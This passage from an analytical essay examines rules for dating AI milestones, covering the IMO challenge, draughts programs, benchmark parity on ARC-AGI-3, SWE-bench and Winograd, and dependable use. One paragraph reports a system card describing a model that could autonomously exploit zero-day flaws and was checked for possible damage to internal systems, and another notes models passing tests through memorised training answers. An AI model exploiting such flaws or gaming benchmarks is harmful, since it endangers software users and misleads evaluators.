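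In 2025 DeepMind had stronger evidence than OpenAI. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points and called the result "a gold medal score", whereas OpenAI chose its own markers. Neither company used Lean. OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote that the IMO had offered to supply Lean versions of the problems immediately after the contest, and that OpenAI declined because it had no plans to use them.

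People in the Lean community noticed the mismatch within minutes. In the discussion *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), one participant suggested relaxing the demands for Lean and open source, since the IMO had verified the solutions. Thaman objected that nobody could waive agreed criteria after the event. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on the challenge's committee, said the challenge's purpose "was absolutely to demand" interactive theorem provers (systems such as Lean) and open-source methods. A week later Harmonic reported a gold-level result for Aristotle, which does write Lean proofs, but Harmonic had not met the requirement to release the program before the contest.

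The perfect scores of 2026 are the least documented. In an August review of its author's forecasts, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several AI systems scored 42 at that July's contest in Shanghai. In 2025 every system had failed on problem 6. The post doesn't identify the systems or their markers, so it doesn't show whether any system met the original terms.

None of the 2024 and 2025 results met all the terms of the IMO Grand Challenge, so the duration depends on how the analyst defines the goal. On Rute's reading, the goal was a gold-level score, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, just under six years after the challenge appeared. On Buzzard's reading, the goal was still open then and is a censored case, at least until someone checks the 2026 systems. The committee's statement of intent favours Buzzard's reading for the milestone named "IMO Grand Challenge". For the looser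 milestone of a gold-level score, the test was the olympiad's ordinary marking, which had existed for decades, and 2019 is only the year in which a well-known group proposed it for machines.

The later AIMO Prize uses the looser version. AI models must read the problems in the same form as human contestants and write solutions that an expert panel can mark. DeepMind's 2025 entry meets these requirements, although the grand prize also requires a competition that the organisers have approved. Two sets of sponsors thus wrote incompatible tests for nearly the same goal, so an analyst must decide whose agreement counts before identifying "the first agreed test".

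### Reddy's list of 1988

Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, included a list of unsolved problems in his 1988 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The association's magazine printed the address that December as *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988). Several of the problems were old aims, so an analyst who treats the list as the posing date gives them a much later start.

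Chess shows the effect best. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, nine years after Reddy's list, 17 after the Fredkin Prize offered money for that feat, and 40 after Simon predicted it. *Artificial Intelligence’s Grand Challenges*, a later review of progress on the list, describes the chess goal as accomplished "in short order", which is fair only if we count from 1988.

Reddy went through the 1988 list again in 2019 in *Grand Challenges in AI*, which dates the chess win to 1996, a year too early, and treats the "accident avoiding car" as achieved in 2005, when driverless cars finished a desert race. The slides for the same talk, *Grand Challenges of AI* (Reddy, 2019), add a third success, the understanding of science textbooks. The evidence is a program from the Allen Institute for AI that failed a New York eighth-grade science exam in 2016 and scored over 90% on it in 2019. That success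 took 31 years counting from the 1988 list, or three counting from the failed exam.

The three-year figure is the time it took to pass one test. The 90% score came from 119 multiple-choice questions without diagrams, on which two earlier kinds of method had already scored 58% and 72%. Passing this test may not amount to understanding a textbook, but Reddy assumed in the ruling that it does.

Reddy also presented a new list for the 21st century, which includes translation between any two of the top 100 languages with less than 5% error. Researchers have worked on machine translation since the 1950s, so this item adds a numerical target to an old aim. Other items, such as "guardian angel" programs that warn people of unexpected dangers, have no numerical target, so they would have no start date under the agreed-test rule.

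### Do tests come too late?

The main worry about the agreed-test rule is that people tend to write tests when success already looks near. The 2026 olympiad is an extreme example. In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence listed tasks that it gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, including solving the hardest problem of that summer's olympiad. AI systems did it in July. The six-month duration measures how close the goal was when it was chosen, and a base rate built from such cases would make every new goal look easy.

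She also notes a problem in a footnote. She had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Her results fit this: by August, AI systems were well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, where a marker or a proof checker can confirm success, but nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Part of the reason may be that developers can also train a system against a test that gives clear marks.

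Prizes outside AI show that a test doesn't always come late. Reddy's slides include the Longitude Prize, which the British government offered in 1714 and John Harrison won 59 years later, in 1773. The other prizes on his list with both dates took three to eight years to win. But these are prizes that somebody won, and the list omits the Google Lunar XPRIZE, which expired in 2018 without a winner, so it has the same bias as a list of solved conjectures.

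Reddy thinks that prizes and deadlines speed up progress. If he is right, some of the short durations are real, but a forecaster can't assume the same pace for a goal without a prize. The slides don't compare the prize goals with similar goals that had no prize, so we can't tell from them how much of the speed comes from the prize and how much from sponsors choosing goals within reach.

Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that a vague goal has no end date either. Because Simon's theorem prediction came without an exact test, its possible achievement dates run from 1976 to never. An exact test at least makes clear what people disagree about. The participants in the Lean thread agreed on what DeepMind had and hadn't done, and argued only about whether to change the terms.

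This reply supports using a test to set the end date, but it doesn't show that the count should start when the test appears. An analyst can take the end date from the test and the start date from an earlier statement or attempt, as with the 31 years for science textbooks, provided that the test measures the original goal. Reddy's translation target fails that condition because it covers a hundred languages, which make 9,900 combinations of source and target, whereas the early researchers mainly wanted to translate Russian into English. If an analyst judged the 1950s aim by the 2019 target, it would stay unmet until machines could handle thousands of language pairs that those researchers had never tried to cover.

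## Counting a first demonstration as the achievement

Few goals have a test as exact as the IMO Grand Challenge's. For most, the evidence that a machine succeeded is a single public demonstration. Under the first-demonstration rule, the date of that demonstration counts as the date of achievement.

One success shows that the task is possible, even if later attempts fail. It usually has an exact date, so nobody has to decide when a slowly improving program became good enough. Some forecasters also want this date more than any other. For example, a bank worried about AI breaking into its computers needs to know when a system can first do it, because an intruder who succeeds only once in twenty attempts still gets in.

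Draughts (checkers in the US) is a good test of the rule because programs have played it since the early 1950s, some of their successes became famous, and a much stronger program later re-examined one of them. AI Impacts took most of its draughts dates from Wikipedia and calls them "somewhat unreliable". Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a better source for most of the history. He led the team behind Chinook, the program that won the world title. The table counts from 1951, the year AI Impacts gives for the first program.

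| Event | Date | Years from 1951 | Goal it might count as meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Strachey's program plays a game | July 1952 | 1 | Play draughts |
| Arthur Samuel's program appears on television | February 1956 | 5 | Beat beginners |
| Samuel's program beats Robert Nealey | 1962 | 11 | Beat a master |
| Chinook takes the title from Marion Tinsley | August 1994 | 43 | Beat the world champion |
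| Schaeffer's team proves that perfect play is a draw | April 2007 | 56 | Never lose |

### From Strachey to Samuel

Sources disagree about when Strachey's program first worked. AI Impacts has it running at Britain's National Physical Laboratory on July 30, 1951. Guinness World Records' *First videogame* says it overwhelmed the laboratory's computer when he tried it that summer, and that the first game took place a year later on another machine, the Ferranti Mark I. David Link, who reconstructed the program, writes in Resurrection, the journal of the Computer Conservation Society, that a first version probably existed by May 1951, but that Strachey's papers date most of the work to June and July 1952. It is therefore safest to treat 1951 as the date of an attempt. Counting from 1952 instead would shorten every duration in the table by one year.

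Strachey claimed that the program played a complete game. Link disagrees, because he found no code to manage the end of a game, detect that it was over or announce a winner. The date of first achievement is therefore doubtful even for a goal as modest as playing draughts.

Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned from earlier games, and IBM showed it on television on February 24, 1956. In his 1997 book *One Jump Ahead*, quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Schaeffer writes that the program could easily beat novices and that IBM's president correctly predicted that showing it to shareholders would raise the share price by fifteen points. AI Impacts, which was unsure how well the program played, took the price rise as weak evidence of at least beginner-level play, but it is better evidence that the program impressed shareholders.

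The 1962 win did much more for the program's reputation. Two editors had asked Samuel for a paper with an appendix on the program's best game, so he looked for a strong opponent. He chose Nealey, whom IBM's *Research News* called "a former Connecticut checkers champion, and one of the nation's foremost players". Schaeffer found that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. No recognised master had ever won that title, and Nealey did not play in the leading tournaments.

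The game was poorly played. The position was a draw, according to later analysis by Chinook, until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he gave up the last piece guarding his back row and let the program get a king. Nine moves later, Samuel's program made a blunder that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance. Samuel's notes praise the program's move as a masterstroke, and Nealey wrote that the machine had "played a perfect ending without one misstep". Schaeffer knew of nobody who had pointed out the program's error before him.

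Nealey won the rematch, played by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 Samuel's program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. After beating Nealey, it therefore won none of the next fourteen games that Schaeffer records. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls Nealey a "self-described" master and the program's later record against people "mixed", which overstates how well it did. The 11-year duration is valid if the goal was to win one game against a decent local player, but wrong if the goal was to beat a master, which is how the public understood the result.

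### Chinook and the proof

Schaeffer's team began work on Chinook in 1989. A year later, the program finished second, unbeaten, in the US championship, which earned it the right to challenge Tinsley. Tinsley had lost only a handful of games in forty years. The American and English federations did not want a computer playing for the human title, so they created a separate man-machine championship. Tinsley won its first match in 1992 with four wins, two losses and 33 draws.

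Those two losses make the first-demonstration rule hard to apply, because the answer depends on whether the goal was to beat the best player in the world in a game or in a match. Chinook first beat him in a game in 1992, during a match that it lost, and it never beat him in a match by playing.

The rematch opened in Boston in August 1994, and the first six games were draws. Tinsley then felt ill and withdrew. In *World Checkers Champion*, Schaeffer (2019) recalls him saying, "I resign the match and the title to Chinook." Schaeffer says the match was to last 20 games, while Deseret News reported 30 at the time, so the players had finished less than a third of it. Tinsley died of his illness less than a year later, so nobody could settle whether he or Chinook was better.

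Schaeffer calls Chinook the first program to win a human world championship in any game, and he acknowledges that it won by forfeit. After Tinsley forfeited, Don Lafferty, whom Schaeffer's team considered the second-best human player, took his place in Boston. The University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* records a tie between Lafferty and Chinook, with one win each and 18 draws. In January 1995 Chinook won a second match against Lafferty with one win and 31 draws. Choosing 1995 instead of 1994 only changes the duration from 43 years to 44, but choosing 1962 shortens it by 32 years.

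The 2007 result does not depend on an opponent's mistakes or health. Schaeffer's team worked backwards from the end of the game to find the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the opening until the lines needed for the proof had known outcomes. The search showed that neither side can force a win and gave the program a way to avoid losing from the starting position. The University of Alberta dates the announcement to April 29, 2007, and *Science* published the proof on July 19. *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007), a news report, describes the team as sifting through 500 billion billion positions, but that is roughly the number of positions in the game, and the proof needed to examine less than a millionth of them.

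Never losing is a much stricter goal than beating people. According to the university, it was clear by 1996 that Chinook was much stronger than any human, so the 56-year duration applies only to perfect play. Richard Bellman, the mathematician who had complained about Simon and Newell's predictions, forecast in 1965 that draughts would be completely decidable within ten years, but it took 42.

### What one success can hide

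Whoever stages a demonstration usually chooses the opponent, and a win over a stronger opponent shows more. Few newspaper readers in 1962 could judge how good Nealey was, so they had to rely on IBM's description of him. The same difficulty arises when a developer picks the problem, customer or route for demonstrating its own system.

A success may also be selected from many attempts. Suppose a program wins one game in ten against an opponent. Over twenty games, its chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If its makers publish only a win, the program will look stronger than it is.

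Even an honest single trial shows little about reliability. A system with success rate *p* succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *pⁿ*. By the usual 95% standard, one safe journey in one attempt by a driverless car therefore rules out only success rates below 5%, and ten in ten attempts rule out only rates below 74%. One success is enough if the forecaster only wants to know whether success is possible. It is not enough to measure skill, though people treated the Nealey game as if it were.

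Nealey won a rematch within about a year, but news of his win did not undo the first impression. Schaeffer collected passages from the 1970s that called computers unbeatable at draughts. In 1992 he asked a member of Canada's main science-funding council why it had refused him a grant for research on the game. The member's answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

Publicity can therefore change how long a milestone takes to achieve, as well as its recorded date. According to the university's page on Samuel, researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored draughts for more than 25 years because they thought the game was solved. The 43 years to Chinook's title include that period of neglect, so a forecaster who uses them to measure how hard draughts was will overestimate the difficulty, partly because of the false achievement date of 1962.

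### Abilities that nobody has announced

IBM advertised a win over one of the country's foremost players before its program could beat one. A first demonstration can also give too late a date, because a developer may have a capability for some time before showing it, as Schaeffer's team did on a small scale. In April 1994 Chinook played a test match against Oldbury, who had beaten Samuel's program in 1966 and then held the official human title. Chinook won three games and drew nine. By agreement with Oldbury, the team kept the score and the games secret until after the match with Tinsley, so the public learned of the strongest evidence of Chinook's ability four months after the test match.

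Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a language model. Signs of strong general ability during training worried the company, so it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026. In tests, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic published the card on April 7, 42 days after internal use began.

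Those 42 days are only an estimate of how long the ability existed before the public knew. The model may have had the ability during training, which would make the gap longer. It may also have gained some of the skill after February 24, since the first internal version was an early one, and that would make the gap shorter. Either way, an analyst who uses April 7 as the achievement date is recording the date of the announcement.

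Six weeks matters little in a duration of 43 years, but it is a large part of the six months between Planned Obsolescence's olympiad forecast and the result, and it matters to anyone whose software has the flaws. Forecasters who need to know when a dangerous capability first exists have the best reason to prefer the first-demonstration rule, but the public date is least useful to them. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave it to selected partners for defensive security work, so most outsiders could not repeat the tests. It did let external testers, including government organisations, evaluate the model for risks such as hacking.

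### What a demonstration needs

A demonstration can reliably date an achievement if an independent judge assesses it, the system repeats it, and the terms are fixed before it starts. The judge should know the field well enough to assess the opponent as well as the machine. In 1962, for example, a tournament official could have told reporters that Nealey was not a former champion.

How many trials are enough depends on the task. Ten may be enough for a task that a system either completes or fails. Draughts between strong players needs far more, because nearly every game is a draw. Chinook and Lafferty played 52 games in their two title matches, and Chinook won two, lost one and drew the rest. This shows that Chinook could compete with one of the best players alive, but three decisive games are too few to show which was stronger. The developer should also report every attempt, including private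 ones, or the calculation about hidden failures applies again.

The terms should name the opponent or the method of choosing one, the number of trials, the help that people may give, and the result that counts as success. They should also define the milestone, not just the prize. Under the rules of the 1994 match, Chinook became champion when Tinsley withdrew, but his withdrawal did not show that Chinook played better than he did.

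Requiring repeated trials need not delay the achievement date. If later trials confirm the first success, an analyst can keep its date, just as mathematicians can date the Kepler proof to 1998 although checking continued until 2014. If they don't, as happened with Samuel's program, the analyst should drop the date. If the developer has stored earlier versions of a system, independent testers can run the same trials on them. The oldest version that passes gives a date for the ability itself, although the ability may have appeared earlier.

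## Counting equality with people on a test as the achievement

The benchmark-parity rule counts a milestone as achieved when a system's score on a fixed test equals the score of a chosen group of people. Unlike a single demonstration, a fixed test gives every system the same questions, has enough of them for luck to even out, and lets outsiders run it again years later.

The rule suits goals that machines approach gradually. In image classification, the ImageNet contest and related papers recorded error rates that fell from 28.2% for the best program in 2010 to about 4.5% in 2015. An analyst can use this record to see when programs passed the human error rate and how close earlier ones came, and anyone who prefers a different threshold can apply it to the same data. The win by Samuel's program over Nealey can't be reassessed against a higher standard in this way, because one game doesn't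 show how the program would have done against a better player.

### Which people?

For ImageNet, AI Impacts used a beginner and an expert level of human performance, which programs passed three years apart. The five people whose results set the beginner level had no time limit, so their scores partly reflect patience. An answer may name five categories for each picture and counts as correct if any of them is right, which makes the task easier than it sounds.

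The expert line came from a study by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, in which two annotators practised on a few hundred images to learn the categories. AI Impacts used the better of the two, who got 5.1% wrong on a sample of 1,500 images. The 95% margin of error for a sample of that size is about 1.1 percentage points either way. The 2015 program's 4.49% falls inside that margin and came from a different set of images, so the program may only have matched the annotator. Nobody knows how well a very talented and practised person would do, because people don't compete at sorting ImageNet photographs.

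Many charts of AI progress rescale every test so that the first published result is 0% and the human score is 100%, which hides the choice of people behind the human score. A program's position on the chart is its gain over the first result, divided by the gain it would need to match people. AlexNet, the 2012 program, cut the 2010 error rate by 12.9 percentage points. Matching the expert annotator would have taken a cut of 23.1 points, which puts AlexNet at 56%. Matching the median of the five untrained people would have taken a cut of only 9.2 points, which puts it at 140%. The choice of first result doesn't affect the date when programs reach the human score, but a weaker first result makes every program below that score look closer to it.

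RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, uses a scale of this kind, on which the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the best score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later. The best score therefore passed the expert level in 2025, but the later figure covers only five of the seven problems, and an average above 1 can include problems on which the experts did better.

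A human score of 100% also doesn't always mean that any one person completed the whole test. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. On each turn the player sees a grid of coloured cells and chooses a move, and has to work out the rules and the aim while playing. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that each game was finished by at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it.

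In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the 25 public games show how much the two meanings differ. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. In total, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. According to a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 100% for the previous test in the series also meant that at least two people had solved each task. The author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the tasks that rank AI systems.

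ARC-AGI-3 is actually scored against a different human baseline, based on how many moves people needed. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI's score on a level is the human number of moves divided by the AI's number, with the result squared. If people need 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer moves than people.

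At launch, the human baseline for each level was the number of moves the second-best tester took. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median of the testers who finished the level, because one lucky run could set the old baseline. If the second-best tester took 20 moves and the median tester took 30, an AI that took 30 would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. ARC Prize estimated the net effect of this change and a looser cap at half a percentage point, but the best AI systems then scored below 1% and had little to gain.

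Even the median is a demanding standard, since it leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, but the 42% completion rate would also suggest an average well below 100%.

### Which conditions?

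On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a language model called GPT-6 Astra. The same day, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for it, from two versions of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both:

- The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down.
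- The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before answering.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
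| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, are the ones widely repeated, but they come from different reasoning settings. At the max setting, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with the most reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

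OpenAI had complained about the test's set-up in July, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Its engineers found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again each turn, with a shrinking record of what it had tried. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

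ARC Prize had a good reason to start with a bare set-up. In its early tests, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, then ran them on the rest. On one game, a harness raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Software written for particular puzzles can raise the score through its programmers' insight, which a test of the model should exclude. The Provider Adapter is different because its features serve any long task and developers can use them in their own products.

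The Provider Adapter result is the better guide for dating the ability. The human testers remembered their own thoughts between moves, so a set-up that erases a model's thoughts gives it a handicap the testers didn't have. On this view, Astra reached parity on September 3, 162 days after the test's release. Under the Standard harness, the goal was still open that day, unless parity means matching the average tester's 48%, which Astra passed under both harnesses. That comparison is rough, because OpenAI's 48% is for the public games and Astra's scores are for the "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize says is harder for both people and machines.

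The Standard harness is still the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. A developer's published figures can also change. TNW, citing Fortune, says OpenAI altered five figures in its launch post after publication. A rival's score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

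A similar dispute arose over machine translation, though there the judges' conditions were what mattered. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Microsoft researchers Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) claimed that their system translated news from Chinese into English as well as professionals did. They also reported that it clearly beat non-professional translators recruited online. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of the machine and human translations. Under this definition, a small study is more likely to find parity than a large one, because it can miss real differences.

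The raters had judged isolated sentences. A translator who renders the same name in two ways, or loses track of whom a pronoun refers to, may still produce sentences that each look fine. When other researchers asked professional translators to judge whole documents, the translators preferred the human versions. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) concludes that weaknesses in the evaluation's design led to the finding of parity, and that the human translations contained significantly fewer errors. Some of the Chinese texts had also been translated from English, which made them easier to translate back.

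*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-tested claims from a 2019 contest for three language directions, using more context and better-qualified judges. It rejected all of them except parity from English into German. An analyst dating "machine translation" in general therefore has the 2018 announcement, which did not hold up under re-testing, and a 2019 result that did hold up but covers only one direction and one kind of text.

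### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra general intelligence

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Information Age quotes him as expecting that people looking back in a few years will date AGI to "about this time". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, and the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

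ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It accepted that Astra had passed its test. At the max setting in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", on the grounds that ARC-AGI-3 is narrow. Each game has fixed rules and a definite end, while the real world is open-ended.

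The foundation's case is stronger than it may look, because the definition covers every skill and the test samples only one kind. Failing at games that untrained people can learn in minutes is good evidence that a system isn't generally intelligent, but passing only removes that evidence. The foundation describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and it expects to write a new test each time AI catches up on the last one. A sceptic will object that a foundation that keeps writing tests never has to call a system generally intelligent.

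That objection has some support in the foundation's earlier statements. ARC Prize had written that we could declare that AGI had arrived once an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans", and it opened its report on human testers by saying that AGI is here when a system can learn like a human. A system had now matched people's learning efficiency on the foundation's own measure. ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, but the launch announcement contains no such warning. It also admits that it wrongly expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people, even on games it could solve. Forrester accuses independent critics in general of shifting the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

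Cost is also an obstacle under some definitions. Open Philanthropy's definition of AGI requires a machine to do the work for no more than a person would charge. Astra's cheapest run in the Provider Adapter cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they finished. Even allowing for the games that people failed, Astra cost several times more.

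The dispute can't settle when AGI was achieved, because the two sides aren't applying the same test. Brockman named no threshold for Astra to cross, and ARC Prize had a threshold but says crossing it isn't enough. The date of parity with people on the game test is reliable only as a date for that test.

### Errors in the test

Some benchmarks mark correct answers as wrong. Suppose people fix 85% of a certain kind of software bug, and a benchmark's automatic checks wrongly reject one correct fix in ten. A program as good as people would score 76.5%. To score 85% it would have to fix 94% of the bugs, so an analyst who waits for 85% will date parity too late. The error does no harm if people take the same faulty test, since they lose marks at the same rate, but it does if the human baseline comes from another source or the analyst treats a score near 100% as success.

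SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to tell how many items are faulty. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, which human annotators had checked to remove errors. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, below the 88% that forecasters had expected. Epoch AI doubted that faulty items were the cause. It estimated the error rate at 5–10% and noted that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

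In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. It judged that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 problems are all sound. The two findings are compatible, because a test that rejects some correct solutions may accept other correct ones. A model can pass such a test by happening to write the fix in the expected form.

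A model can also pass because it has seen the fix before. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers answers matches the human score before it has the skill. SWE-bench Verified therefore had one fault that delayed the date when models matched people and another that brought it forward, and the two may not cancel out.

Keeping test questions secret gives limited protection, because a developer can generate millions of similar ones without seeing the originals. ARC Prize scores models on private puzzles, but while checking Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC test, its staff noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number code, though nobody had told it the codes. They inferred that similar puzzles had featured heavily in its training. The foundation responded by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike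 the public ones.

Even a mathematics test, where each answer is right or wrong, can need correcting. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems. The hardest tier had 50 problems at launch and has 43 in the corrected set. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer on file is wrong, so its score can jump after a correction even though the model hasn't changed. Removing problems also changes scores, since 20 correct answers are 40% of 50 problems but 47% of 43. A crossing date is comparable with earlier scores only if somebody re-runs the older models on the corrected test, or at least re-marks their saved answers.

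### Does the test stand for the goal?

A test can have a fair human baseline, fair conditions and an accurate answer key, and still measure the wrong thing. The Winograd Schema Challenge is a clear example. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed it in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds by passing for a person in conversation. Levesque thought the Turing test rewarded trickery, and he wanted questions that had definite answers, were easy for people, and required a machine to have common sense.

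To answer each question, the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same, so the reader has to know something about objects and containers. Because the two sentences differ by one word, Levesque expected that a program could not find the answer by counting which words tend to appear together.

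For some years the challenge seemed as hard as he had intended. The best entry in a 2016 contest answered 58% of the first-round questions correctly. By 2019, language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on thousands of similar questions scored about 90%. In one study, ordinary people scored about 92%. Under the strict parity rule, the challenge would therefore have lasted a little longer, but most researchers treated it as beaten. Counting from 2011, it had lasted eight years.

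The goal behind the Winograd Schema Challenge, giving machines common sense, was much older than the test. John McCarthy was writing about programs with common sense by 1959, so an analyst who equates the test with the goal would get a duration of sixty years. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who developed the challenge with Levesque, reject that equation in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history they wrote with three colleagues. They accept that machines passed the test, but not that the machines had acquired common sense. By their account, common sense was still a censored case, meaning a goal not yet achieved, when machines passed its best-known test.

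The test failed partly because its questions contained more clues than Levesque had expected. In some, one candidate answer is more closely associated with the other words in the sentence, and a model trained on billions of sentences can exploit that association. Also in 2019, other researchers built a larger set of questions, called WinoGrande, and filtered out many such clues. People scored 94% on it, while the best models scored 79%. The same kind of model could therefore be close to people on one set of questions and fifteen points behind on another meant to measure the same ability.

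Defenders of benchmarks reply that a test ought to fail this way. Researchers discovered that the challenge was a poor stand-in for common sense because they had written it down, scored machines on it and examined what the winners could and couldn't do. Had they relied on impressions of how sensible a program seemed, they might have been wrong for longer, as people were about draughts after 1962. This is a good reason to measure, but not to keep 2019 as the year machines gained common sense. An analyst who learns that a test was a poor stand-in should withdraw the date for the goal and keep the date for the test.

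## Counting dependable use as the achievement

A program can match people on a fixed set of questions and still not help people who need the work done. Under the dependable-use rule, a milestone therefore counts as achieved only when people can rely on the system in ordinary conditions.

One argument for counting dependable use as the achievement is that it matches what people wanted when they set the goal. In 2000, for example, the US Congress set a target for a third of the country's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. A single successful demonstration would not have met that target.

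The other argument is that a technology changes the economy and society only when people use it. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which distinguishes four things that people often confuse. Invention is the development of a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation is the development of products that use the method. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads. Each has its own pace, and a breakthrough in methods can come decades before its effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that benefits and risks arrive "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

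One of their examples is a tool that Epic, an American maker of hospital software, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses. An analyst using benchmark parity might have recorded a success that the dependable-use standard would have ruled out.

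The rule requires some people to rely on the system, but not a large number. It therefore corresponds to adoption in Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme, and waiting for wide diffusion would be a stricter rule.

### Dating the driverless car

General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair showed a model of America in 1960, with motorways on which automatic radio control kept cars a safe distance apart. Historians of driverless cars often start there, but it is a weak first statement of the goal of a driverless car, because the cars still had drivers, and the lanes had curved sides to help them stay in lane.

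Serious attempts came in the 1980s. Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich fitted a Mercedes van with cameras and computers, and by 1987 it could drive itself along an empty stretch of motorway at up to 96 km/h. Other laboratories had slower vehicles earlier, so 1987 may be a year or two late. There was no agreed test until 2002, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert.

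Two drives in 1995 are also candidates for the end date. A later car from Dickmanns's team traveled more than 1,500 km between Bavaria and Denmark and did about 95% of the driving itself, although a person had to step in every 9 km or so. A car from Carnegie Mellon University went from Pittsburgh to San Diego, about 2,850 miles, with a computer steering for 98% of the way and people working the pedals.

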